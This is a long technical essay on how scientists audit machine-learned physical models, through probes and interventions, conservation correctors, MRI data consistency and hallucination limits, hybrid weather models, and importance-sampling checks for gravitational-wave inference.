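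Bottleneck models at least contain named quantities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a physical quantity in a network that had not been trained to produce it. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

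Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this law should need only a little further training to predict forces. They fine-tuned the network on examples of forces, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

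Each of five samples of solar systems led to a different wrong formula for the force. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. Under that formula the force would vary by less than a factor of two, whereas the true force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also produced a wrong law.

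Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for particular tasks. They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks fine-tuned to output the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had earlier been trained to predict moves, which they could do without tracking the whole board.

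Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. The formula fitted to the probe's output did contain 1/r², but also an extra term that doesn't belong there.

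Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A probe recovered the gas's internal energy with a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but only because the network learned the quantity during the test.

The second objection is to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were unrelated at first. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that training only partly repaired this. A network with a distorted map of space can hardly calculate distances, or the forces that depend on them.

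Liu and colleagues trained networks on continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well. This makes sense because a network with two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one, which after a short time step Δt is roughly 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt², where r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with many positions can continue the curve without calculating any force, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Using more positions also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone favours encoding the ellipse over the force.

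The wrong formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained don't prove that the original network lacked information about the force, since fine-tuning may have destroyed it. But Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network uses the force, because Liu and colleagues could read force about as well from networks that seem to fit ellipses. The evidence that those networks fit ellipses also comes from probes. To find out whether a network uses the force, someone would have to change its internal representation of the force and check whether the planet's predicted motion changes accordingly.

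### Changing the rock under a borehole

A model of underground temperature has been tested in this way. *In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (O'Malley, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes In-Context Earth, a small transformer trained on borehole measurements from the United States. It predicts the temperature at a given place and depth from 20 nearby measurements. Its average error was 4.7°C, compared with 6.4°C for a model with built-in heat physics. It also worked without retraining in Alberta, Australia and the United Kingdom, with errors of 2.2 to 6.2°C.

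The researchers then trained probes to read properties of the rock that the network had never received, such as the thickness of the crust and the speed of seismic waves. For 39 properties, physics predicts whether an increase should make the rock warmer or cooler. They shifted the latent state in the direction that a probe linked to an increase, such as thicker crust, and checked whether the predicted temperature moved the right way. It did for 37 of the 39 properties, compared with the 19 or 20 expected from guessing.

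The intervention was necessary because an auditor who relied on probe accuracy alone could have preferred the wrong network. Probes of a plainer version of the network were often more accurate than those of In-Context Earth, but the plainer version's temperature moved in the right direction for only 26 properties.

The evidence is limited. O'Malley and colleagues checked the direction of each temperature change but not whether its size was realistic. They also made the shift in the last layer, one simple step before the output. A property that tends to occur in warm places could pass such a test even if the network doesn't use it to work out the temperature. They did find that the latent state helps predict most of the properties even after allowing for location, nearby temperatures and the network's own prediction. This supports the claim that the latent state contains information about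 those properties, but it is weaker evidence of how the network uses that information.

### Two tests for a readout

A readout should stay accurate in conditions that differ from those used to fit it. In ordinary data, many quantities rise and fall together, so a probe for one can succeed by tracking another. Testing the probe on data where the two quantities don't move together reveals this.

The readout should also pass an intervention test, in which changing the quantity inside the network changes the final output in the physically correct way. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes a careful version for networks that generate video. The researchers shifted the latent state towards rightward motion, but only in videos where an object would otherwise have rolled left. They kept everything else the same, including the random numbers that start each video, so any object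 that rolled right did so because of the shift. *Physics Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to Walrus, a network that simulates physical systems.

Engineers could also run this test on the DIII-D controller by shifting its latent state towards "boundary 2 cm too far out" and checking whether the coil voltages change in a way that would pull the plasma inwards. If the voltages stay the same, the controller probably doesn't use the boundary estimate, however well it agrees with EFIT. A temperature map decoded from GraphDOP's latent state would need the same test before forecasters could use it to explain a bad forecast.

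A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The shift may have been too small, or it may have produced a latent state that never occurs in normal use. The test also requires knowing the right response in advance. O'Malley and colleagues had data on 80 properties of the rock, but they had a clear expectation from physics for only 39.

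## Do physical constraints restore the lost checks?

Testing whether a readout represents the quantity it is named after requires access to the network's internals. Engineers can instead make the output obey known physics, for example by requiring that a forecast neither create nor destroy water. An auditor would then know at least that the output is physically possible.

A soft constraint is a penalty during training for breaking a rule. A hard constraint ensures that the output obeys the rule, often by adding a fixed calculation after the network to correct its output. Suppose a weather network predicts that, over six hours, evaporation adds 100 units of water to the air and the water held in the air grows by 10 units. Then 90 units must fall as rain or snow, but the network predicts 60. The ratio of required to predicted precipitation is r = 90/60 = 1.5.

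A soft constraint adds a term such as λ(r − 1)², here 0.25λ, to the error that training minimises, where λ sets the weight given to the violation. Training pushes r towards 1, but r can still differ from 1 in a new forecast. A hard constraint rescales precipitation everywhere, here by 1.5, so the water budget balances in every forecast. Other hard constraints are built into a network's design. For example, a chemistry model can calculate forces from the slope of an energy.

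### Matching the measurements

In imaging, the usual constraint is data consistency, which requires the output to reproduce the measurements. A soft version adds the squared residual ‖y − Ax‖² to the training error, where x is the image, A the forward model and y the measurements. A hard version in MRI converts the network's image back to k-space, replaces the network's values with measured ones wherever those exist, and converts the result back to an image. *Deep MRI Reconstruction* (2019) describes an early system, KIKI-net, that alternates between a network working on the image and another working on k-space, with a data consistency step in between.

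*Uncertainty-Aware Null Space Networks for Data-Consistent Image Reconstruction* (2023) describes a design in which the network can change only what the scanner doesn't measure. The network outputs a change to a simple initial reconstruction. A fixed calculation then removes every part of the change that would alter the measurements and adds the rest, which lies entirely in the null space, to the reconstruction.

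Suppose an image has three pixels, and the scanner measures only the sum of the first two, x₁ + x₂ = 10, and the third, x₃ = 4. The true image is (5, 5, 4). The simple reconstruction splits the 10 evenly and happens to be right. The network, trained on images with a bright first pixel, produces a correction of (6, −2, 1). A correction preserves both measurements only if it raises one of the first two pixels by as much as it lowers the other and leaves the third unchanged, so the calculation reduces this one to (4, −4, 0). The output is (9, 1, 4). Its residual is zero, because 9 + 1 = 10 and the third pixel is 4, but the first two pixels are wrong.

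Without the constraint, a large residual could have exposed a bad network. With it, the residual is zero for good and bad networks alike.

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) proposed maps that separate the errors a residual can reveal from those it can't. The method splits an image into a part that the measurements determine reliably and a part that they don't. For example, the answer (9, 2, 4), which violates the first measurement, splits into (5.5, 5.5, 4) and (3.5, −3.5, 0). The measurements alone give (5, 5, 4) for the first part, so its error map is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which anyone can compute. The map for the second part compares (3.5, −3.5, 0) with the same part of the true image, which a hospital doesn't have.

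They tested the idea on simulated brain scans with a third of the usual k-space data. In one example, an adult brain like those in its training data, a learned network had visibly fewer null-space errors than two methods that use no training images. In another, from a data set of children with epilepsy, that advantage was gone and false structures appeared. Another false structure appeared in all three methods' images but not in the null-space maps, because it came from an error in the simulated measurements.

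The maps can therefore help to trace a fault, but the null-space map works only in tests where the true image is known. Data consistency repairs the errors that the other map shows, which people could already find without the true image.

### How wrong can a consistent image be?

Outside knowledge can still limit the error. If pixel values can't be negative, the possible answers in the example run from (0, 10, 4) to (10, 0, 4), which are √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, apart. Any answer that fits the measurements and has no negative values is therefore wrong by at most 14.1, and we can calculate this limit without the true image.

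The same range limits the accuracy any method can guarantee. For (9, 1, 4), the truth could be as far away as (0, 10, 4), a distance of 12.7. The safest choice is the midpoint, (5, 5, 4), but even that could be off by 7.1, half the length of the range.

Iagaru and colleagues extended this reasoning to real imaging in May 2026. They define a measurement's feasible set as all the realistic images that could have produced it, allowing for noise up to a maximum of ε. The set's diameter is the distance between its two most different images.

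They first showed which false details a consistent method can add. The output and the true image must each match the measurements to within ε, so the measurements that the two images would produce can differ by at most 2ε. The scanner must therefore barely register the false detail. The detail also can't be larger than the diameter of the feasible set.

Any method that gives a single, realistic and consistent answer cannot avoid some false details below half that diameter. Suppose two brains, one with a small cyst and one without, give almost the same measurements. A method that draws the cyst for the first patient will also draw it for the second, and one that leaves it out for the second will miss it in the first. Training with added noise, a common way to make networks more stable, doesn't help, because a network that is insensitive to small differences in the measurements will also produce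 similar images for both patients. The only remedies are better measurements or more knowledge of which images are possible.

This worst-case result shows that the method will be wrong for some possible patient, but not how often such patients come in. Hallucinations could be unavoidable and still be very rare in practice.

The guarantees also require the forward model and the noise limit to be right, and the output to be both consistent and realistic. No general method can certify that an image is realistic. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the diameter from a limited collection of images, which can only make it too small. The estimate therefore gives a minimum for the possible error, but not a safe upper limit.

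### A cyst the scanner can't see

To apply the theory to MRI, Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain images for pairs that would give nearly the same measurements at eightfold acceleration. None were close enough, so they made their own pairs. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part that would change the measurements, and pasted the rest into another scan, blending the edges.

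A pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain) and added blood vessels both remained after this treatment and still looked realistic. When the researchers simulated measurements of the altered brains and gave the measurements to a standard reconstruction network, the cyst and the added vessels were missing from its output. If a patient had that cyst, the network would have produced an image that matched the data but left the cyst out.

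A larger mass, by contrast, left a clear trace in the measurements, and the version without that trace looked quite different from the original. A method consistent with the measurements therefore couldn't have invented or hidden the mass in its original form. It was unclear whether the altered version could pass for real tissue.

This new check needs no true image. A radiologist who doubts a spot could ask for a version of the scan without the spot that still fits the measurements. If that version looks realistic, the scan can't establish whether the spot exists, but if it looks distorted, the measurements support the spot. The method requires a known, linear forward model and a person to judge what looks realistic, and it covers only the details someone thinks to test.

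The MRI experiment made reconstruction harder than it usually is in hospitals. The acceleration was two to four times what hospitals commonly use, and the researchers simulated a single receiver coil, which provides less information than several coils. A cyst that was invisible in the experiment may therefore be visible in a hospital scan.

They found the same division in satellite images, which a network sharpened from a resolution of 10 metres to 2.5 metres. Buildings in good condition and buildings in poor condition could give the same coarse image, so no method could tell their condition from that image. But when they tried to remove a group of houses without changing the coarse image, the houses only blurred. So if a method's output is consistent with the coarse image and shows houses there, their presence can be trusted.

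The researchers could also search the satellite images automatically, because they could cut 179 of them into more than 160,000 small patches and find many that matched. The network's worst-case errors were close to half the estimated diameter, which is the lowest possible. This suggests that it produced answers near the middle of the range. Such answers are safe but blurry, like an image that splits a total of 10 evenly between two pixels whatever their true values.

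### Balanced budgets in weather and climate models

Most AI weather models enforce no conservation laws, according to *WIND* (2026). One reason is that most of them are trained on ERA5, which doesn't strictly conserve mass or energy because data assimilation keeps adjusting the modelled atmosphere towards the observations. A network that copied ERA5 perfectly would therefore fail a strict conservation test.

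Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added hard constraints to FuXi, a learned weather model. After each step, their software sets negative rain and humidity to zero. It then rescales humidity to conserve dry air, precipitation to balance the water budget, and temperature to balance the energy budget. FuXi made better forecasts with these corrections than without them, especially at longer lead times. Precipitation improved most, because the model predicted less drizzle. Sha and colleagues also point out that a forecast can break a conservation law without being inaccurate.

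Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, measured how much a corrector improves physical consistency and how much it improves accuracy. They took ACE2, a network that simulates the global atmosphere from days to decades, and trained copies of it further with and without its corrector. In three-day forecasts, the mass of dry air drifted by 0.06 pascals of surface pressure with the corrector and by 1,332 pascals without it, which is more than 1% of the atmosphere. Without the corrector, the model also predicted negative precipitation over a third of the globe. These figures may overstate the corrector's benefit, since the original ACE2 had already been trained with it.

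The corrector improved physical consistency much more than accuracy. It lowered the error in near-surface temperature by 1% after one day and 0.7% after three. It lowered the precipitation error by 2.6% after one day and made no difference after three, but it raised that error by about 2% over forecasts of 10 and 30 days.

Zhang and colleagues then switched the corrector off in copies trained with it. One day ahead, these copies had precipitation errors 60% higher than those of copies trained without it. The networks trained with the corrector had come to depend on it, just as the gauge's second stage depended on the fault in its first. At 10 and 30 days, however, they did 13% and 16% better than the networks trained without it, which contradicted the researchers' prediction. The experiment used only three training runs per version.

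Adding a constraint after training can also increase a model's errors. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes related climate models with an optional energy constraint, which adds the same amount to the temperature everywhere after each step. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on in two versions trained without it, precipitation errors at 30 days rose by 7% and 10%.

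### A perfect budget and a failing network

Three of the four researchers who had improved FuXi later found a worse problem when they trained another atmosphere model with a water corrector (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026, *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*). The corrector balanced the water budget to the limit of the computer's precision at every step, but the correction needed grew from 2.4% to 24.1% over 18 passes through the training data. Before correction, the network's global precipitation was 4.0% too low at the start of training and 19.8% too low at the end. After correction, the error shrank from 1.7% to 0.5%, so anyone who saw only the corrected output would have concluded that the model was improving.

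The corrector has its own null space. Suppose the network predicts 30, 20 and 10 units of rain in three regions, and the budget requires 90. The corrector multiplies by 1.5 and outputs 45, 30 and 15. If the network predicts 15, 10 and 5 instead, the corrector multiplies by 3 and outputs the same rain. The training loss depended only on the corrected rain, so nothing kept the network's own total from drifting. Chapman and colleagues didn't establish why it drifted downwards.

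They fixed the problem by scoring the network's rain before correction and adding the soft penalty (r − 1)², while keeping the hard corrector for the final output. The required correction fell below 1% within one pass through the data. In a short follow-up experiment, either change alone prevented the drift. Zhang and colleagues found similarly that in ACE2, also scoring the uncorrected rain made the network less dependent on the corrector and slightly improved the corrected one-day forecasts.

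Chapman and colleagues conclude that a balanced budget is no longer an independent check once a corrector enforces it, and that developers should track the size of the correction instead. This would give auditors a useful intermediate quantity, but only if developers publish it. ACE2 uses the same kind of precipitation corrector, but its published tests omit the size of the correction, so readers can't tell from them whether ACE2 has the same problem. Chapman and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they haven't shown that their own model's corrected forecasts got worse.

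Even a published correction doesn't identify which quantity was wrong. In the opening example, the network predicted 100 units of evaporation, 10 of storage and 60 of precipitation, and the corrector changed the precipitation to 90. If the true evaporation was 70, the original 60 was right and the corrector introduced an error. The corrector always changes precipitation because its designers chose that quantity to absorb the difference. The broken river model likewise adjusted its stored water to make its water budget balance.

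### Molecules without clashes

Co-folding models sometimes produce overlapping atoms and distorted bonds. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection*, remove these with a hard constraint that looks for the nearest arrangement of atoms that breaks no rule:

minimise ½‖x − x̂‖² subject to C(x) = 0

Here x̂ is the network's arrangement, x is the corrected one, and C lists the violations. A large complex can have 13 million constraints, too many to solve together quickly. The Gauss-Seidel method solves them one at a time, moves only the atoms involved, and uses the new positions for the next constraint.

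Suppose three atoms sit on a line at 0, 2 and 4 Å, and neighbours must be at least 3 Å apart. Separating the first pair moves those atoms to −0.5 and 2.5. The second pair is now only 1.5 Å apart, so the method moves its atoms to 1.75 and 4.75. This brings the first pair too close again, but by less than before. Further sweeps bring the atoms closer to −1, 2 and 5, where both pairs are 3 Å apart. Chen and colleagues use 20 sweeps. They also built the calculation into training, so the network learns from the corrected positions.

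On the PoseBusters benchmark, all of the new model's structures were physically valid, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3 and 28% for Boltz-1, the model it was based on. Accuracy did not improve. The new model placed 61% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, compared with 62% for Boltz-1 and 73% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model in the comparison, at 79%, but only 88% of its structures were valid. The new model refines a structure in two steps instead of 200 and runs about ten times faster.

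A further test showed that making structures valid does not necessarily make them more accurate. Chen and colleagues cut Boltz-1 to two steps without retraining it, which lowered its score for local agreement with measured structures from 0.641 to 0.592 (1 is perfect). Applying the projection to the finished output made every structure valid but did not improve the score, which was 0.589. Retraining with the projection raised it to 0.632. They didn't retrain a two-step model without the projection, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the constraint and how much from retraining for two steps.

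In *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) enforced physical validity without retraining by making small corrections during the last 40 or so of 200 steps. On the protein complexes in PoseBusters, validity rose from 50% to 100% for Boltz-2 and from 59% to 100% for OpenFold-3. The share of ligands in the right place stayed at 62% for Boltz-2 and 73% for OpenFold-3. The validity score covers only the rules their method enforces, so they also ran independent checks of bond geometry and atom packing, and found no new damage.

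Removing clashes may remove a warning that a prediction is wrong. When Masters and colleagues filled ATP's binding pocket with bulky rings, overlapping atoms showed that several of the predictions were wrong. A projection would push the atoms apart but could leave the ATP close to where it was. How much chemists would lose is uncertain, because Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that most violations are small flaws in structures that are otherwise roughly right. They also describe a case in which Boltz-2x, a version of Boltz-2 that steers towards valid structures, gave five physically valid predictions with the same wrong position, so neither a validity test nor a comparison of the five would have raised doubt.

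A physical constraint excludes impossible answers, but it doesn't show which of the remaining answers is true or where an error arose. In the three-pixel image, no consistency rule can distinguish (5, 5, 4) from (9, 1, 4), but measuring the first pixel would.

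## Do hybrid designs restore the lost checks?

A network with a physical constraint still does nearly all of the computation. A hybrid design assigns part of it to an explicit physical calculation. Chemists do this on a small scale when they correct directly predicted forces with energy-based ones every eighth step, as do MRI networks that include a data consistency step. Larger hybrids differ in which part of the computation the physics handles, and this determines which checks people can still run.

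### A physical core with learned corrections

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, Google's two-part model of the atmosphere. A dynamical core solves the equations for large-scale motion and heat. A neural network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation, as parameterizations do in a conventional climate model. Each part calculates how fast temperature, wind and moisture are changing, and the software combines these rates to step the simulation forward. Training adjusts the network through hundreds of such steps, so it learns to work with the core.

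NeuralGCM's state between steps consists of temperatures, winds and other physical quantities, so forecasters can compare it with balloon measurements. They can also track water, because the dynamical core moves it sideways while the network works on one vertical column of air at a time. If the network removes 5 mm of water from a column, precipitation must have exceeded evaporation there by 5 mm. With the original NeuralGCM, forecasters couldn't tell whether that meant 5 mm of rain and no evaporation, or 8 mm of rain and 3 mm of evaporation.

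Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) separated precipitation from evaporation in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*. They trained an extra network to predict precipitation and calculated evaporation from the water budget. The average error in mean precipitation was 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 mm for 37 conventional climate models, but maps of evaporation at a single moment contained unrealistic artefacts. A second version predicted evaporation and calculated precipitation. Its evaporation maps looked normal, but it sometimes produced negative precipitation. For example, if a column gains 3 mm of water and the network predicts only 2 mm of evaporation, the calculated precipitation is −1 mm.

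Negative rainfall is an easy error to notice. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, reports that the newest NeuralGCM versions clip negative precipitation values. Auditors would need to know how often this happens, just as they need to know the size of a corrector's adjustments.

The network can also hide faults in the core. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) describes the network's training target as the difference between the core's output and ERA5. That difference includes the effect of the missing clouds and any numerical errors in the core, so the network is trained to correct both.

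Yuval and colleagues found such a fault when they traced some unstable runs to a drift in average surface pressure, which reflects the total mass of the air. They ran the core without the network and saw a similar drift, so the network couldn't be the only cause. They then let the network adjust surface pressure and held the global average fixed in long runs. This made the model more stable, but the learned part now helps compensate for a weakness in the physical part. They could locate the fault because the core runs on its own, whereas a model that consists of a single network has no separate core to test.

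A model with a physical core can still behave unphysically in new conditions. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) warmed the sea surface in NeuralGCM by 2 and 4 K. For each degree of warming, global precipitation rose by 4.1%, compared with 3.4% in conventional models. But the air near the bottom of the tropical stratosphere cooled far too much, and the southern jet stream moved towards the equator instead of towards the pole.

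They think NeuralGCM probably learned the cooling from a misleading correlation in its training data. In recent decades the seas have warmed while changes in carbon dioxide and ozone have cooled the stratosphere. The model receives sea temperatures but no data on either gas, so its network could learn to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere.

The model also overestimated the strength and size of North Pacific storms by 50 to 63% after three days. Chen and colleagues couldn't say how much of the storm error came from the core and how much from the network. They suggested disabling the network and comparing the core with a version on a finer grid. The design allows this experiment, but they left it to future work.

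A learned part can also be an equation that people can read. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the climate model ICON-A in which equations discovered from data replace part of the hand-written physics. This improved agreement with observations, but only after the modellers recalibrated the new equations together with the existing sub-models. The tuning problem that Lenhard describes therefore still applies when the learned equations are readable.

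### A classical structure with learned settings

*MarsNet* (Mengwall and Battalio, 2026) gives its learned parts much less freedom. Mengwall and Battalio wanted a record of Martian weather that doesn't depend on a conventional atmospheric model. Existing reanalyses of Mars combine spacecraft measurements with such models, and their temperatures can differ by 10 K where measurements are sparse.

MarsNet keeps the form of data assimilation. Every two hours of Martian time, it makes a forecast in physical units, compares it with new observations and corrects it. The forecast includes named processes, such as heating by dust. Training sets the strength of each process but can't reverse its direction. An extra learned term covers effects these processes miss, but it can change the temperature by at most 1 K per Martian day.

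The correction to most parts of the state follows a fixed formula:

Δx = g × k × d, with k = s²/(b² + o²/n)

Here d is the average nearby innovation, b is the uncertainty of the forecast, and o is the error of the observations. n is the number of nearby observations, capped at 16, and s² is the share of the forecast's variance that belongs to the part being corrected. Training adjusts the shares s², a factor that multiplies the stated observation errors, and g, which must lie between 0 and 1.

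Suppose there is only one part, so that s equals b, and the forecast and a single observation are each uncertain by 2 K. Then k is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. If the observation is 3 K warmer than the forecast, the correction is at most 1.5 K. Training can shrink the correction by lowering g, but it can't push the estimate past the observation. An engineer who suspects that MarsNet gives an instrument too much weight can look up these numbers, which is impossible with GraphDOP.

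Mengwall and Battalio tested the influence of a single observation by making one temperature profile 1 K warmer and running the system again. The estimate there rose by about 0.25 K. The change faded to about a third within 200 km to the north and south and 400 km to the east and west. Most of it disappeared within hours, but part returned at the same time of day for about a week. This follows from the design, in which one part of the state carries departures from the usual daily temperature cycle over to later days.

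MarsNet estimated near-surface temperature more accurately than three existing reanalyses on measurements that none of the four had used, with an error of 4.2 K compared with 4.4 to 5.4 K. It was the least accurate of the four in the highest layer compared, with an error of 6.9 K compared with 5.5 to 5.9 K. Its surface pressure error at the Curiosity rover was 10 pascals, compared with 20 to 46 for the reanalyses, but MarsNet had trained on pressure readings from other periods and the reanalyses had used none. Its wind estimates were less accurate than a long-term average.

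The researchers also ran MarsNet with its weights from before training. Its temperatures were almost as accurate as the trained version's, so most of the accuracy on temperature comes from the fixed structure and from tables fitted to observations beforehand. Training cut the surface pressure error on a larger set of measurements from 28 to 17 pascals but made the dust estimates worse. This comparison is a useful audit because it shows how much the learned part contributes.

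Even in a hybrid model, a named parameter may not mean what its name suggests. Mengwall and Battalio warn that a learned rate can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. A high value for heating by dust could reflect the real dust, or it could make up for warm air that the model fails to transport.

### A learned forecast that steers a physical one

ECMWF has tested the reverse arrangement, in which a learned forecast corrects a physical one. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*. They first run a version of AIFS, which is better at large weather patterns. Then they run the physical IFS and pull its large patterns towards those of AIFS, leaving anything smaller than about 2,000 km to the physics. The pull is an extra term in the IFS equations:

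rate of change of X = physics − (X_IFS − X_AIFS)/τ

X is either temperature, adjusted for humidity, or the rotation of the wind, and τ is 12 hours. If the IFS is 2 K warmer than AIFS and the physics adds no further difference, the gap shrinks to about 0.7 K in 12 hours. The pull builds up over the first half-day. It acts only in the troposphere because AIFS isn't consistently better than the IFS higher up.

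The researchers compared sets of 50 forecasts from 207 start dates between October 2025 and May 2026. Nudging extended the useful range of IFS forecasts by up to two days in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. It also gained 12 to 24 hours of lead time in predicting tropical cyclone tracks, without making intensity forecasts less accurate. Forecasts of surface temperature and wind at weather stations improved by only 1 to 3%, and forecasts of tropical humidity were about 2% worse during the first six days.

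AIFS alone was about as good as the hybrid at forecasting most large-scale weather and clearly better at forecasting surface temperature. But its coarser grid made its cyclone winds 23 to 30 knots too weak, while winds from the hybrid and the ordinary IFS were 10 to 15 knots too weak. The hybrid is therefore most useful for forecasts that need both large patterns and local detail.

Forecasters can inspect the nudging at every step and rerun the forecast without it. If a storm goes to the wrong place only in the nudged forecast, the nudging from the learned model is probably at fault. The researchers also found a fault in their own setup this way. When they nudged the divergence of the wind, which measures how air spreads out, tropical pressure forecasts got worse in a pattern that matched the atmosphere's twice-daily tide. They traced the problem to one wave in the nudged divergence and stopped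 nudging that variable.

These comparisons can show that AIFS steered the storm wrongly, but not why. Nudging also weakens the energy budget check, because it adds or removes heat without any physical process, and forecasters have to include that heat in the budget.

### A fast answer that physics can check

With gravitational waves, physicists can let a neural network produce the whole answer and then check it against an explicit calculation. Merging black holes send out ripples in space, and physicists use recordings from detectors such as LIGO to infer the black holes' masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. For any proposed set of values, a physical model predicts the signal, and a formula called the likelihood gives the probability of the recorded data given that prediction and the detector's known noise. Standard software tries huge numbers of these sets of values one after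 another.

DINGO is a network that learns from simulated signals to generate plausible sets of values directly, typically in under a minute. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, added a check that gives each proposal a weight:

w = likelihood × prior / q

The prior is how plausible the values were before the measurement, and q is how likely the network is to propose them. A proposal gets a lower weight if the network generates it too often and a higher weight if too rarely. The weighted proposals then follow the distribution implied by the physical model and the prior, even where the network was somewhat wrong.

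The weights also show how well the network did. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four weights of 1 give n_eff = 4²/4 = 4, so all four proposals count fully. Weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 100²/9,412, or about 1.06. One proposal then has almost all the weight, which is a warning that the network failed. The efficiency is n_eff divided by the number of proposals.

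Dax and colleagues analysed 42 mergers with 100,000 proposals each. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the signal and 4.4% with another that takes more computation, so a typical event still had thousands of effective samples. For one event, reweighting reduced the average disagreement with a standard code more than tenfold.

The efficiency was very low in several cases with known problems: 0.1% and 0.4% for an event contaminated by a burst of detector noise, about 0.001% for a recording that contained such a burst and no signal, and about 0.01% for data the researchers had altered to mislead the network. Later users have made the check part of their procedure. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) requires an effective sample size of about 500. *Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing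 using deep learning* (2025) computes the weights with the likelihood from a standard analysis package, so the check doesn't depend on DINGO's own code.

The check can miss two kinds of error. One is an error in the likelihood itself. Suppose the signal model leaves out an effect that makes black holes look 5% heavier. The network learned from the same model, so its proposals and the likelihood agree, the efficiency is high, and every mass is 5% too large. The gauge's aged wire had the same effect on the residual. Comparing two signal models helps, but both could share an error. For most of the 42 events, their results agreed closely.

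The other blind spot is a region that the network never proposes. Suppose the data fit two positions in the sky equally well, and the network generates only the first, in the right proportions. All the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the answer is missing. DINGO's training makes this unlikely, because it heavily penalises the network for giving almost no probability to the true values. For one event, Dax and colleagues also started from the proposals of a standard code, which could have contained a region that DINGO had missed. The total probability of the data came out almost the same, though they acknowledge that this test wasn't fully independent.

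### Monitors that can override a controller

In a car or a tokamak, a check has to work before an action takes effect, because analysis afterwards is too late. An independent safety monitor watches the system and takes over if a learned controller is about to cross a limit. The monitor's designers don't need to understand how the controller computes its actions.

A car travelling at 39 mph (17.4 m/s) that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 17.4²/(2 × 7), or about 22 m, to stop. A simple monitor could brake whenever something is in the car's path and less than 25 m away. It wouldn't have to classify the object as a vehicle or a bicycle, so the changing classifications in the Tempe crash wouldn't have affected it.

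The car in Tempe came with a monitor of this general kind, Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off. Although Uber's software was a staged pipeline, the same monitor could override an end-to-end network, because it responds to the road and the car's motion.

Investigators could use a record of the monitor's interventions to see when the controller came close to a limit, but not which part of the controller was wrong. The monitor needs sensors that don't fail together with the controller's, and a safe action to take. Braking is usually safe for a car, although false alarms can cause violent stops. In a tokamak, a monitor might have only milliseconds to act.

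### What the checks cost

NeuralGCM keeps a physical core but still needs far less computing than X-SHiELD, a physical model with a much finer grid. In 24 hours, NeuralGCM simulates about 70,000 days of weather on one specialised chip, while X-SHiELD simulates 19 days on 13,824 processor cores. In forecasts of up to 15 days, NeuralGCM had lower errors than ECMWF's physical ensemble for almost all variables.

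The original version was often unstable, and only 22 of its 37 runs lasted the full 40 years. The version trained on satellite rainfall data completed all but one of its 732 runs, each 22 years long, but Yuval and colleagues had chosen it as the most stable of several copies trained from different random starting points.

MarsNet also needs little computing time, about 13 hours to train and an hour to process a Martian year. Nudging saves no computing, because ECMWF still has to run the full physical model. It adds about 9% to the computing that model needs, plus less than a minute per forecast for AIFS. But ECMWF can switch off the nudging and still have its ordinary forecast.

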